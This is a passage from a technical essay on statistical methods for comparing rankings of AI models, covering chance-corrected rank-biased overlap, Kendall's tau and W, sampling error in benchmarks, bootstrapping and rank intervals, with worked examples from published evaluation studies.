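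*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) uses truncated RBO to compare human and AI rankings of 13 AI-written answers, and notes that RBO has no standard ranges for interpreting a score. The average score of random rankings gives at least one reference point. The paper puts about 86% of the weight on the top five, which corresponds to p = 0.8 under the prefix-weight formula. At that p, random rankings of 13 answers score 0.31 on average, and identical rankings score 0.95.

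### Correcting RBO for chance

A simple correction rescales the score so that chance level becomes 0 and a perfect match becomes 1:

Corrected RBO = (RBO − chance level)/(maximum − chance level)

Correcting for chance gives the same result with all three formulas. Extrapolated RBO adds p⁵ to truncated RBO, but it also adds p⁵ to the chance level and the maximum, so the term cancels in both subtractions. Renormalised RBO divides all three quantities by 1 − p⁵, which cancels in the division. For B A C D E with p = 0.9, the extrapolated figures give (0.900 − 0.819)/(1 − 0.819), and the truncated figures give (0.310 − 0.229)/(0.410 − 0.229). Both equal 0.447 when calculated from unrounded values.

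| Ordering | Kendall's tau | Corrected RBO, p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A B C E D | 0.8 | 0.974 | 0.922 | 0.899 |
| B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.184 | 0.390 | 0.447 |
| C A B E D (legal models, partial credit) | 0.4 | −0.046 | 0.067 | 0.098 |
| E D C B A | −1 | −0.386 | −0.437 | −0.449 |

The correction makes it easier to see which scores are well above chance. Ma and colleagues compared benchmarks on six reward models, and the two older benchmarks had a truncated RBO of 0.373. The chance level for six models with p = 0.8 is 0.353, so their corrected score is only 0.05, while the new benchmark's is 0.57.

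The corrected scores still depend on p, and a reversal still doesn't reach −1. Lombardo wanted a correction that keeps −1 and 1 fixed, moves the average to zero and leaves tau unchanged. A straight-line rescaling like the one above can't do all of this, so he joined two quadratic curves at the average.

He designed it for weighted versions of tau and Spearman's correlation whose weights depend on both rankings at once, because their averages generally aren't zero. AP correlation and Vigna's weighted tau don't need it. Each of their calculations takes weights from only one list, so reversing the other list changes the sign of the result but not its size, and the values average to zero.

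### When tau and RBO give opposite verdicts

To find how often chance produces a particular RBO score or higher, which an average doesn't show, one can count how many of the 120 orderings score at least that high, as with tau. All three formulas give the same p-values because they rank the orderings identically.

For p below about 0.897, the six highest-scoring orderings are the ones that start with A B, whatever the order of the other three. The worst of the six lose (1 − p)(p²/3 + p³/4), because they have one wrong model in the top three and one in the top four. The best of the other 114 orderings, A C B D E, loses (1 − p)p/2, which is more for any p in this range.

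Two rankings therefore pass a one-sided 5% test on RBO if they agree on the first and second models, and the bottom three places don't matter. This leads to opposite verdicts on two orderings (RBO with p = 0.8):

| Ordering | Tau | One-sided p-value for tau | Extrapolated RBO | One-sided p-value for RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B E D C | 0.4 | 0.242 | 0.932 | 0.050 |
| B A C D E | 0.8 | 0.042 | 0.800 | 0.208 |

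The ordering A B E D C passes the RBO test, at exactly 6/120, but fails the tau test. The ordering B A C D E passes the tau test but fails the RBO test, because the 24 orderings with the right winner score higher. Both results are valid because the tests measure different kinds of agreement.

RBO can't provide statistically significant evidence of disagreement between complete lists of five. Of the 120 possible orderings, 20 tie for the lowest score, so a test for unusually low agreement can't give a p-value below 20/120, or about 0.167.

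### Choosing the measure after seeing the rankings

The value of RBO's p alone can decide whether a result is significant. With p = 0.8, seven of the 120 possible orderings score at least as high as A C B D E, which swaps second and third place, so its p-value is 7/120 = 0.058. With p = 0.9, it scores above three of the orderings that start with A B, and its p-value falls to 4/120 = 0.033. Both values of p are common in the literature, so a researcher could easily justify either one after seeing the results.

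SciPy's page on the test advises choosing the significance threshold before analysing the data. The measure, RBO's parameter p and the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test should also be fixed in advance. Trying both tau and RBO has a fairly small effect here. Five orderings pass a one-sided test on tau and six pass on RBO with p = 0.8, but three pass both, so accepting either result produces false alarms for 8 of the 120 orderings, or 6.7% instead of the 5% for RBO alone. Switching from a two-sided to a one-sided test on tau after seeing a single swap has a larger effect, tripling the rate of false alarms from 2 orderings in 120 (1.7%) to 6 (5%).

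Chance agreement is most misleading when a researcher picks the best of several comparisons. If a researcher makes ten independent comparisons between unrelated rankings of five models, the chance that at least one pair matches exactly or differs by a single swap of adjacent models is 1 − (115/120)¹⁰, or 35%. A paper that reports only the closest match therefore needs to include the total number of comparisons.

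Selecting the data can have a similar effect. Steigerwald and Albrecht found too little agreement among their nine judges at first, so they kept only the 137 of 253 subject lines that at least six judges had put in the same quality category. The values of tau they report come from this filtered data. The filter may well have removed subject lines that were hard to judge, but it also selects for agreement, so the counts for random orderings no longer apply.

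### Pooling several comparisons

Five models give weak evidence in one comparison, but several comparisons can add up. Suppose two independent comparisons of five models each differ by one swap. Neither passes a two-sided test alone. Together they have 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible outcomes, and the pooled p-value is the share of those with at most two discordant pairs in total:

- no discordant pairs: 1 outcome
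- one discordant pair: 4 + 4 = 8 outcomes
- two discordant pairs: 9 + 9 + (4 × 4) = 34 outcomes

If two independent comparisons of five models have two discordant pairs in total, the probability of agreement at least that strong by chance is 43/14,400, or about 0.003 one-sided and 0.006 two-sided. Two comparisons with two discordant pairs each have one-sided p-values of 0.117 separately, but their pooled one-sided p-value is 386/14,400, or about 0.027.

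(Multiplying the separate p-values would be wrong. For two single swaps it gives 0.0017, which leaves out equally good outcomes such as a perfect match in one comparison and two discordant pairs in the other.)

A small pooled p-value is evidence that at least one pair of rankings is related. One strong match can produce it even if the other pair is unrelated, so the pooled value shouldn't replace the separate results.

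The calculation also requires the comparisons to be independent. Two benchmarks can both be compared with the same reference benchmark if they would be unrelated to each other under the hypothesis being tested. But if one of the two were a copy of the other, its single swap would add no information, and the correct one-sided p-value would still be 0.042, not 0.003.

### Kendall's W for many rankings

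For three or more rankings of the same models, researchers often use Kendall's W, also called the coefficient of concordance. Add up each model's ranks across all m rankings, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then, without ties,

W = 12S/(m²(n³ − n))

For five models this simplifies to S/(10m²). W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total.

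Suppose the reference ranking is A B C D E and two tests each swap one pair, giving B A C D E and A B C E D. The rank totals for A to E are then 4, 5, 9, 13 and 14, with an average of 9. The squared differences from that average add up to S = 25 + 16 + 0 + 16 + 25 = 82. The maximum possible S is 90, so W = 82/90 = 0.91.

W also has a chance level. For m rankings, W = (1 + (m − 1)r)/m, where r is the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings. If the rankings are unrelated, r averages zero and W averages 1/m, which is 0.5 for two rankings, 0.33 for three and 0.05 for twenty. A W of 0.4 is therefore hardly better than chance for three rankings but far above it for twenty.

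The usual significance test treats m(n − 1)W as a chi-squared variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the three rankings above, this gives a p-value of 0.027. Of the 14,400 ways to order the second and third rankings, only 40 give a W at least as high, so the exact p-value is 0.0028. The approximate p-value is about ten times too large here, which makes the test too cautious, and an exact count is just as easy.

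W also assumes that the rankings are independent, but rankings from AI benchmarks and judges often aren't. If two of three rankings are identical and the third is unrelated, W averages 0.56, compared with 0.33 for three unrelated rankings. Benchmarks that share questions can raise W in the same way, though by less, because a model that happens to do well on the shared questions moves up in both rankings.

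Judges can overlap in the same way. All four AI judges in Steigerwald and Albrecht's study were OpenAI models. Their average tau with one another was 0.68, compared with 0.54 among the counsellors and 0.54 between counsellors and AI judges. These figures fit better with the AI judges sharing some preferences that the counsellors lacked than with the AI judges simply being more consistent. If the AI judges had applied the counsellors' standards with less noise, their average tau with the counsellors should have been around 0.6, though the gap between that and the observed 0.54 is small.

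Counting those four judges as independent would make a W for the whole panel look more convincing than it should. Combining their verdicts into one ranking before calculating W would be more cautious. Some dependence would remain, because all nine judges ranked subject lines for the same 23 emails, and a model that was lucky with those emails would have been lucky with every judge.

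## How errors in the test scores reorder five models

Even two tests that measure exactly the same ability often rank five models differently. Each test has a finite number of questions, so a model's score depends partly on which questions the test includes. A model that would answer 78% of all such questions correctly might score 80% on one set of 500 and 76% on the next. If another model's true accuracy is 80%, the two can easily swap ranks between tests.

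### Expected tau between two tests of the same ability

Take one pair of models and let q be the chance that a single test puts them in the correct order. Two independent tests both get the pair right with probability q², and both get it wrong with probability (1 − q)². The pair is concordant in either case. It is discordant when only one test is right, which has probability 2q(1 − q). A concordant pair counts as 1 in tau and a discordant pair as −1, so the pair's average contribution is

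q² + (1 − q)² − 2q(1 − q) = (2q − 1)²

The expected tau between the two tests is the average of (2q − 1)² over all the pairs. The pairs aren't independent, since an unlucky score for A affects all four of A's pairs, but the formula still holds because the expected value of an average is always the average of the expected values.

A pair that each test orders correctly 90% of the time (q = 0.9) contributes (2q − 1)² = 0.64 when we compare the two tests. When we compare one test with the true order, the pair contributes 2q − 1 = 0.8. On average, a test therefore agrees better with the true order than with another test of the same quality.

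*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 data tables for comparing prediction methods, derives the same result in different notation. It assumes that a model's score on each table is the model's own average plus normally distributed noise, with the same standard deviation σ for every model and table. Expected tau for a benchmark of N tables is then the average of erf²(gap × √N / 2σ) over all pairs of models, where the gap is the difference between the two models' true averages. Here erf is the error function, and its value for each pair equals 2q − 1.

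### Five models and 500 questions

Suppose models A to E have true accuracies of 80, 78, 76, 74 and 72%, and each test has 500 new questions. The standard error of a model's accuracy a is √(a(1 − a)/500), which is between 1.8 and 2.0 points here. If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.7 points. Dividing the true gap by 2.7 and using the normal curve gives q:

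| True gap (points) | Number of pairs | q | Contribution to tau | Chance that two tests disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 35% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 13% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.95 | 3% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.3% |

Average tau between two sound tests of the same ability is 0.63, so they order nearly two of the ten pairs differently on average. They put A and B in different orders 35% of the time (34% with the exact standard error for that pair, 2.58 points). Both percentages ignore occasional exact ties. Average tau between one test and the true order is 0.77.

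The same calculation works for the five legal research models. If their measured scores were their true accuracies, and the errors in those scores were independent, the rankings from two new sets of 413 questions would have an expected tau of about 0.70. Using the measured scores probably overstates the gaps between the models a little, because measured scores tend to be more spread out than true ones.

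Rank-biased overlap (RBO) with a low p depends mainly on whether two rankings have the same model in first place. In the 500-question example, A comes first on 74% of tests, B on 21% and C on 4%, so two tests have the same winner with probability 0.74² + 0.21² + 0.04², or about 60%.

With p = 0.5, two rankings with different winners have an extrapolated RBO of at most 0.5, so about 40% of comparisons between two equally good tests score that low. The average is 0.71, although no single comparison can score between 0.5 and 0.776. The averages with p = 0.8 and p = 0.9 are higher, at 0.85 and 0.92, but only because the scores expected by chance are higher too. After correction for chance, the averages for all three values of p are between 0.53 and 0.55.

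### How agreement grows with the number of questions

| Questions per test | Standard error of a difference | Expected tau between two tests | Expected tau with the true order | Chance that two tests disagree on A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 47% |
| 500 | 2.7 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 13% |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2% |

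For large benchmarks, *STRABLE* proves that the expected disagreement, 1 minus expected tau, shrinks in proportion to

exp(−gap² × N / 4σ²) / √N

where the gap is now the one between the two closest models, since every other pair settles sooner. This fast decline only starts once the benchmark is fairly large. In the example, going from 500 to 2,000 questions divides the disagreement by 3.5, while going from 2,000 to 8,000 divides it by about 43. Most tests with a few hundred questions are still in the slow part of the curve.

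The proof also gives a way to estimate how close a ranking is to the true one, which nobody can observe. The rankings from two very large benchmarks disagree with each other twice as much as either disagrees with the true ranking. At realistic benchmark sizes, the factor is between 1 and 2. It was about 1.41 on the STRABLE data and is 1.6 in the 500-question example.

STRABLE splits its tables into separate groups of up to 54 and reports an average tau of about 0.86 between rankings from two groups of 54. By fitting the theoretical curve, it estimates a tau of 0.90 between rankings from two benchmarks of 108 tables and 0.93 between its own ranking and the true one. The 0.93 could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.95 depending on the factor, and it relies on the fitted curve holding beyond 54 tables.

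They also drop the assumption that every pair is equally noisy. How reliably one model beats another then depends on the average gap between them divided by how much that gap varies from one table to the next. In their example, one rival trails the best model by 0.05 but has similar strengths and weaknesses. Another trails by 0.20, but its gap varies five times as much. The best model beats the second rival less reliably, even though that rival is much worse on average.

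Agreeing on the winner can require fewer questions than agreeing on the whole order. With equal noise, the theory's bounds imply that the required number is multiplied by (smallest gap / gap between the top two)². If the best model leads by 4 points and the closest pair elsewhere is 2 points apart, a quarter of the questions is enough. In the evenly spaced example, agreeing on the winner requires as many questions as agreeing on the whole order.

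### Two kinds of shared questions

The example assumes that the models' errors are independent, but the models all answer the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers all their scores and has less effect on the differences between them. If r is the correlation between two models' results across questions, the variance of the difference between equally noisy scores is multiplied by 1 − r. With r = 0.5 for every pair, 500 questions separate the models as well as 1,000 did with independent errors, and expected tau rises from 0.63 to 0.78.

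Two tests may also share questions, which raises their agreement without making either test more accurate. Suppose half of the 500 questions appear in both tests and each model answers a shared question the same way both times. The errors in the two tests then have a correlation of 0.5, expected tau between the tests rises to 0.73, and the tests disagree about the order of A and B 25% of the time instead of 35%. Each test's expected tau with the true order is still 0.77, and would be even if all the questions were shared and the two rankings were identical.

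### Measuring the ceiling

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured q directly instead of deriving it from a formula. They chose small sets of questions from large benchmarks. For each size of accuracy gap between two models, they counted how often a small set put the models in the same order as the full benchmark. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, no method of choosing ten questions matched the full benchmark's order more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, even random selection matched it more than 90% of the time.

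That is better than the 77% in the example, probably because the models tended to get the same questions right, which reduces the noise in the differences between their scores. If q is 0.9 for neighbours, expected tau for five evenly spaced models rises to about 0.85. The calculation that assumes independent errors is therefore a cautious starting point, and question-by-question results allow a better estimate.

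They summarise each small test by the smallest accuracy gap at which it orders models correctly at least 80% of the time. The 80% threshold is common in planning experiments but lenient for comparing rankings, because two independent tests that each order a pair of models correctly 80% of the time (q = 0.8) still disagree about that pair 32% of the time.

*BenchBrowser* measures how much sampling error limits tau. The tool searches many benchmarks for questions about a particular use, and its developers compare how eight models rank on those questions and on an established benchmark for that use. They also compute two ceilings for tau. One is the tau between the full established benchmark and a random sample from it, and the other is the tau between two random samples. Each sample has as many questions as the search found, and each ceiling is an average over 50 random draws.

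They subtract the tau for the search results from the first ceiling and treat a large difference as evidence that the two sets of questions measure different things. But they calculate that tau from two small sets of questions, so the second ceiling is the fairer comparison. In the 500-question example, the two ceilings would be about 0.77 and 0.63 if the full benchmark were very large. The difference would then be about 0.14 even if the search results were a random sample from the same benchmark. This problem probably doesn't change their main finding, because the two ceilings were fairly close on most of their tasks and the tau for the search results was often far below both.

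The second ceiling can be too high if the samples overlap. Two random samples that each contain half of a benchmark share half of their questions on average, and this much overlap raised expected tau from 0.63 to 0.73 above. Using separate groups of questions, as STRABLE did with tables, avoids this problem.

Such a ceiling is an average, so a single comparison can exceed it by luck. But if two tests like those in the example have a tau of 0.6, sampling error alone can explain the disagreement.

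### Resampling questions or resampling models

A researcher who has only one set of results can estimate how much tau would vary by bootstrapping, which means recomputing it on many new samples of the same size, drawn from the data with replacement. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, so there is a choice of what to draw. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, explain how the choice changes what the resulting interval means:

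| What the bootstrap redraws | What the interval describes |
|---|---|
| Questions | The same models on other questions of this kind |
| Models | Other models of this kind on the same questions |
| Both | Other models of this kind on other questions of this kind |

Researchers judge automatic scores for summaries by their correlation with human ratings. One study tested 95% confidence intervals for this correlation by splitting both the summarization systems and the texts in half, computing an interval from one half, and checking whether it contained the correlation in the other. On three datasets, it did so 58 to 70% of the time when the interval came from resampling the texts, 76 to 81% when it came from resampling the systems, and 82 to 98% when it came from resampling both.

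This check is demanding because the correlation in the second half also has sampling error. If both halves are equally noisy, an exact 95% interval for the true correlation would contain the second estimate only about 83% of the time. Redrawing both the systems and the texts therefore looks adequate or somewhat cautious, while redrawing only the texts clearly leaves out much of the uncertainty about new systems.

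Adding questions doesn't remove that uncertainty. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), scoring many more texts narrowed the intervals from redrawing both systems and texts by 14% and 12% on two datasets, but narrowed those from redrawing the systems alone by only 1% and 6%.

Redrawing models hardly works when there are only five. A sample of five drawn with replacement contains on average 5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) = 3.4 different models, and only 4% of samples contain all five. Repeated models tie with themselves, so tau-b, which adjusts for ties, is the natural version to use. If the two original rankings are identical, tau-b is undefined for samples that contain only one model and 1 for all others, so the 95% interval runs from 1 to 1. That interval would imply complete certainty about other models based on only five. If the original rankings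 differ by one adjacent swap, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

Drawing different sets of five from a larger group is a better guide. Hariri and colleagues did this with their twenty reasoning models. The standard deviation of tau between sets was 0.21 on AIME 2024, between 0.11 and 0.14 on the three other competitions, and 0.08 when they pooled the questions from all four. The choice of models still mattered with more questions, but less.

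The bootstrap also assumes that the models are independent draws from some population, which is rarely true. Models from one family often share training data, design and methods, so they tend to have the same strengths. A third version of the same model therefore adds less evidence than a model from a new developer. Including several models from one family can also make two tests seem to agree more generally than they do, because the tests may easily agree that a large version beats a small one and still disagree about models from different developers.

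Neuhof and Benjamini create this kind of dependence in their simulated leaderboards by giving blocks of models correlated scores. With real data, a researcher could resample whole families of models instead of single models. But the five legal research models come from only four developers, so there would be four families to draw from instead of five models.

Redrawing questions is more informative with five models, but it has its own bias. The measured scores already contain sampling error and the bootstrap adds more, so models with close scores swap ranks too often. When the observed agreement is high, most bootstrap values therefore fall below it. This may explain why the observed correlation was at the very top of its interval in the comparison of forecasts for simulated call centres and real organisations.

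Some intervals apply only to the questions and models already tested. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, have models answer the same questions repeatedly and calculate the uncertainty, σ, in each model's estimated average. They divide the difference between two models' estimates by the combined uncertainty, √(σ₁² + σ₂²), and convert the result into a probability that the order is correct. A ratio of 1.645 gives 95%. But σ reflects only the limited number of attempts, so the probability applies only to this set of questions. In a competition with 30 questions and 80 attempts at each, an order could have a very high probability of being correct and still change with another 30 questions.

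### What rank intervals add

A single tau doesn't show which pairs of models are uncertain. A tau of 0.8 between two rankings of five models could come from swapping two models that are too close for a test of this size to separate, or two that one test clearly puts in the wrong order. An interval for each score difference distinguishes these cases. A rank interval, like Arena's rank spread, shows each model's plausible places.

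Neuhof and Benjamini calculate a range of plausible ranks for each model by testing every pair of models for a difference, preferably by comparing their results question by question. For each model, they count how many others are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, using stricter thresholds to allow for the number of tests. If two of five models are significantly better than a given model and none is significantly worse, its interval runs from third to fifth place. The method guarantees at least a 95% chance that any one model's interval contains its true rank, but it doesn't guarantee a 95% chance that all the intervals do.

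*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, by Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, instead estimates a region that has a 95% probability of containing all the models' true scores at once. It counts two models as separated only if one is ahead throughout that region. With five models, this requires a gap of 3.3 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary test on one pair.

The table applies both rules to the five legal research models, using the published scores and standard errors and treating the models' errors as independent:

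| Model | Fully correct (%) | Plausible ranks, one model at a time | Plausible ranks, all five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 1–3 | 1–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2 | 3–5 | 2–5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8 | 4–5 | 2–5 |

Claude Sonnet leads GLM by 7.3 points, with an unadjusted 95% interval of about 0.8 to 13.8. This lead is significant on its own, but not after adjusting for Sonnet's comparisons with all four other models, so Sonnet could plausibly rank anywhere from first to fifth. Analyzing the scores question by question would probably narrow these ranges of ranks.

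RBO with a low p would be an unreliable summary here, because it depends mostly on which model ranks first, and the data can't establish which of the top three is best. If those three were equally good and well ahead of the others, two new tests would have different winners two thirds of the time.

The usual shortcut is to bootstrap the scores and record each model's range of ranks, but these ranges are unreliable when models are equally good. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, they contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied but only 66% of the time when some were. Their own method's ranges did so at least 98% of the time in both cases.

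They also examined fifteen language models on individual subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. In high school macroeconomics, the intervals showed distinct groups of models. In abstract algebra, they overlapped almost completely, so the data didn't support any particular order. Tau between the abstract algebra ranking and any other would still be a definite number, but it wouldn't show that the abstract algebra ranking was mostly noise.

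Rank intervals allow for noise but don't necessarily correct for bias. Chatzi and colleagues ranked twelve models using the preferences of humans and of three AI judges. Rank sets based only on an AI judge's preferences were often inconsistent with the human preferences. The researchers therefore combined many AI preferences with fewer human ones to correct for the bias.

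## What comparisons of real AI rankings have found

### When the whole list and the top of the list part

Developers often test models in smaller languages with machine translations of English benchmarks. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, checked whether translations of MMLU, the English multiple-choice test, rank models in the same order as tests written in the local language. They ran 29 models on seven pairs of tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. For each pair they report tau-b and how many models the two top threes and top fives share:

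| Native test | Questions | Tau-b | Shared in top 3 | Shared in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 545 | 0.89 | 1 | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 1,614 | 0.88 | 2 | 5 |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 534 | 0.87 | 1 | 5 |
| Norwegian quiz | 3,600 | 0.85 | 1 | 4 |
| Danish citizenship tests | 668 | 0.82 | 1 | 3 |
| Estonian exam questions, second set | 224 | 0.72 | 2 | 3 |
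| Facts about Sweden | 1,292 | 0.51 | 1 | 3 |
| Danish tests, culturally neutral questions only | 31 | 0.66 | 3 | 5 |

The last row gives the Danish comparison using only the questions that need no local knowledge. Tau-b falls to 0.66, but the two rankings have the same models in their top three and top five. Thellmann and colleagues attribute the low tau to the test's small size. With 31 questions, each answer is worth more than three percentage points, so models in the middle and at the bottom easily change places, while the strongest are far enough ahead to stay on top.

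The Swedish exams show the opposite pattern. They have the highest tau in the table and the same five leaders as the translated test, but the two top threes share only one model. Suppose the translated test puts A, B and C in its top three and the Swedish exams put A, D and E in theirs. B and C then beat D and E on one test and lose to them on the other, so four of the ten pairs are discordant and, barring ties, tau among the five leaders is at most 0.2. In the 31-question comparison it is at least 0.2, because the top three beat the other two on both tests. For someone choosing among the five leaders, the 31-question comparison is therefore more consistent, even though its overall tau is much lower.

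The overlap counts are also coarse. Two unrelated rankings of 29 models share at least one of their top three 29% of the time, so the single shared model in five of the rows is little evidence of agreement. A complete match of the top five is much stronger evidence, because chance produces it once in 118,755 comparisons. Thellmann and colleagues can safely conclude that the translated test finds the same leading group as three of the native tests, but their figures don't support relying on it for the order within that group.

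In search evaluation, Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, dispute a claim that an AI tool called Umbrela can replace people in judging whether search results are relevant. The claim was based on 75 systems from TREC 2024, for which the rankings from Umbrela and from human judges had a tau of 0.89. But the human judges ranked Umbrela's top system fifth, and Umbrela ranked the human judges' top system sixth. Another system ranked fifth with Umbrela and 28th with the human judges. Its developers had built it to exploit AI judging by using a language model's relevance judgements to order the results.

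Those few places limit rank-biased overlap (RBO). At every depth d down to 27, at least one system in Umbrela's top d is missing from the human top d, so agreement can't exceed (d − 1)/d. Extrapolated RBO is therefore at most 0.75 with p = 0.9 and at most 0.31 with p = 0.5, even though tau for the same two lists is 0.89. Both limits are far above the chance levels for 75 systems (0.13 and 0.03), so the lists may still have a good deal in common near the top.

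### Studies that report both measures

*MinosEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both tau and RBO for short lists. It compares methods of ranking several AI answers to the same open-ended question, checking each method's ranking against one made by people. One of its data sets has 405 Chinese exam questions with six answers each. The methods include ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, and BERTScore, which compares meanings. Two others use an AI judge, one to score each answer separately and the other to rank all six together. The paper's own method, also called MinosEval, treats factual and open questions differently.

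The published RBO scores must be extrapolated, since truncated RBO for six items can't exceed 0.47 with p = 0.9. The chance levels are then 0.33 with p = 0.5 and 0.78 with p = 0.9. The corrected columns put chance at 0 and a perfect match at 1:

| Method | Mean tau | RBO, p = 0.5 | Corrected | RBO, p = 0.9 | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| BERTScore | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
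| AI judge, separate scores | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| AI judge, all six together | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| MinosEval | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.48 |

ROUGE-L's 0.79 is almost exactly what random rankings would score, and the best method scores only 0.10 higher. On two other data sets with two to four answers per question, every method scores above 0.91 with p = 0.9. The chance level there is 0.95 for two answers, 0.90 for three and 0.86 for four, so these scores are hard to interpret without correcting for chance.

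The third row is more interesting. Moving from BERTScore to a judge that scores answers separately more than doubles tau, from 0.13 to 0.31, but corrected RBO with p = 0.5 rises only from 0.11 to 0.15. The judge apparently improved the order further down much more than it improved the choice of the best answer. (Separate scores also produce ties, and the way the researchers broke them may have cost the judge some first places.)

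The two measures can also order methods differently. On another set of 683 questions, BLEU, a second word-matching method, scores higher than ROUGE-L on tau (0.15 versus 0.13) but lower on RBO with either value of p. These gaps are too small to support any conclusion.

Each list has only six answers, but averaging over hundreds of questions makes even slight agreement detectable. Tau between random rankings of six items has a standard deviation of 0.35, so the average over 405 independent questions has a standard error of about 0.018. ROUGE-L's mean tau of 0.05 is 2.8 standard errors above zero, so ROUGE-L probably agrees with people slightly more than a random ranking would, though far too little to be useful.

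Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, used both measures on longer lists of search systems from TREC. They got relevance labels from language models by asking for written judgements and by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activations. They ranked the search systems by each set of labels and compared these rankings with the one based on human labels. Measured by tau, the probe-based rankings were fairly consistently closer to the human ranking. The results were more mixed for RBO with p = 0.9, and the written judgements sometimes matched the top of the human ranking better.

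### How the choice of models moves tau

Clarke and Dietz also recalculated tau after dropping the systems that people judged weakest. Without the bottom 15 of the 75, tau fell from 0.89 to 0.84 (0.85 in another passage). It was 0.51 among the best 20 and 0.56 among the best 15.

Counting pairs explains the first drop. The 75 systems form 2,775 pairs, of which about 153 are discordant if tau is 0.89. The best 60 form 1,770 pairs, of which about 142 are discordant if tau is 0.84. That leaves about 11 discordant pairs among the 1,005 that include at least one of the 15 weakest systems, or 1% (2% if tau for the best 60 is 0.85). Almost any judge can tell a poor system from a good one, but tau gives each such pair the same weight as a pair of closely matched systems. Adding a few poor systems therefore adds hundreds of easy agreements.

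The values could be lower at the top even if Umbrela judges strong systems as well as weak ones. The leaders' scores are closer together, so errors of the same size reverse more pairs among them. Human rankings are noisy too, and people had judged only 27 of the track's 301 queries, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. It would be fairer to compare these values with the agreement between two separate sets of human judgements of the same 20 systems. But for someone who wants to know whether Umbrela can identify an improvement on the best existing system, 0.51 is much closer than 0.89 to the relevant figure.

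The effect can be stronger with fewer models. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, publish the average scores of eleven models in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge. The models come from four families and range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Between the mathematics and reasoning rankings, 14 of the 55 pairs are discordant, which gives a tau of 0.49. Now keep only the five models with the best overall averages:

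| Model | Mathematics (%) | General reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 63.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.4 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 57.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.4 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.1 | 79.8 |

Five of the ten pairs are discordant, so tau is exactly 0. The mathematics scores are well spread out, but four of the five reasoning scores lie within 1.5 points of one another. Extrapolated RBO with p = 0.9 is 0.91, well above the chance level of 0.82, because both rankings put Qwen3 32B first. Even so, 20 of the 120 possible orderings score at least that high, so the exact one-sided p-value is 0.17. The tau of 0 for five models doesn't justify concluding that mathematical and general reasoning are unrelated skills, since the results for the eleven models suggest otherwise.

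A high tau across models of very different sizes may also mean only that both tests separate large models from small ones, since large models beat small ones on nearly any test. Thellmann and colleagues' 29 models range from 0.4 to 123 billion parameters, so they checked whether the translated test improves predictions based on a model's size and its score on a reading test in the same language. For the Swedish exams, adding the translated test raises the share of the variation in scores that a regression explains from 85.6% to 98.4%. For the Danish citizenship tests, the share rises only from 95.1% to 96.0%, and the improvement stops being significant when they leave out any one of three model families. Yet tau is similar in the two cases, at 0.89 for the Swedish exams and 0.82 for the Danish tests.

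### The same models under different priorities

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) changed the weights instead of the questions. They scored 121 models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy, then averaged the scores using six sets of weights. One set is equal, and the other five reflect the priorities of healthcare, coding assistance, customer service, content moderation and research. Among the top 15 models under equal weights, the average tau between the rankings from two sets is 0.455 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.57), so switching sets reverses 27% of the pairs on average.

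They also report an average tau of 0.775 for all the models. This figure compares the equally weighted ranking with rankings under 10,000 random sets of weights, whereas the 0.455 for the top 15 averages over all pairs of the six chosen sets. In their published ranks for the top 15, tau between equal weights and the other five sets averages 0.57, so using equal weights as the reference for both figures removes more than a third of the gap. The wider range of models probably accounts for much of the rest, because the top 15 lie within seven points of one another and the full list includes models that score below 60. The random weights may also differ less from equal weighting than the chosen ones do.

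The top of the ranking is less stable than one would expect from 0.775. Across random sets of weights, on average only two thirds of the usual top five remain in the top five, and eight different models come first at least once.

### Agreement across many benchmarks

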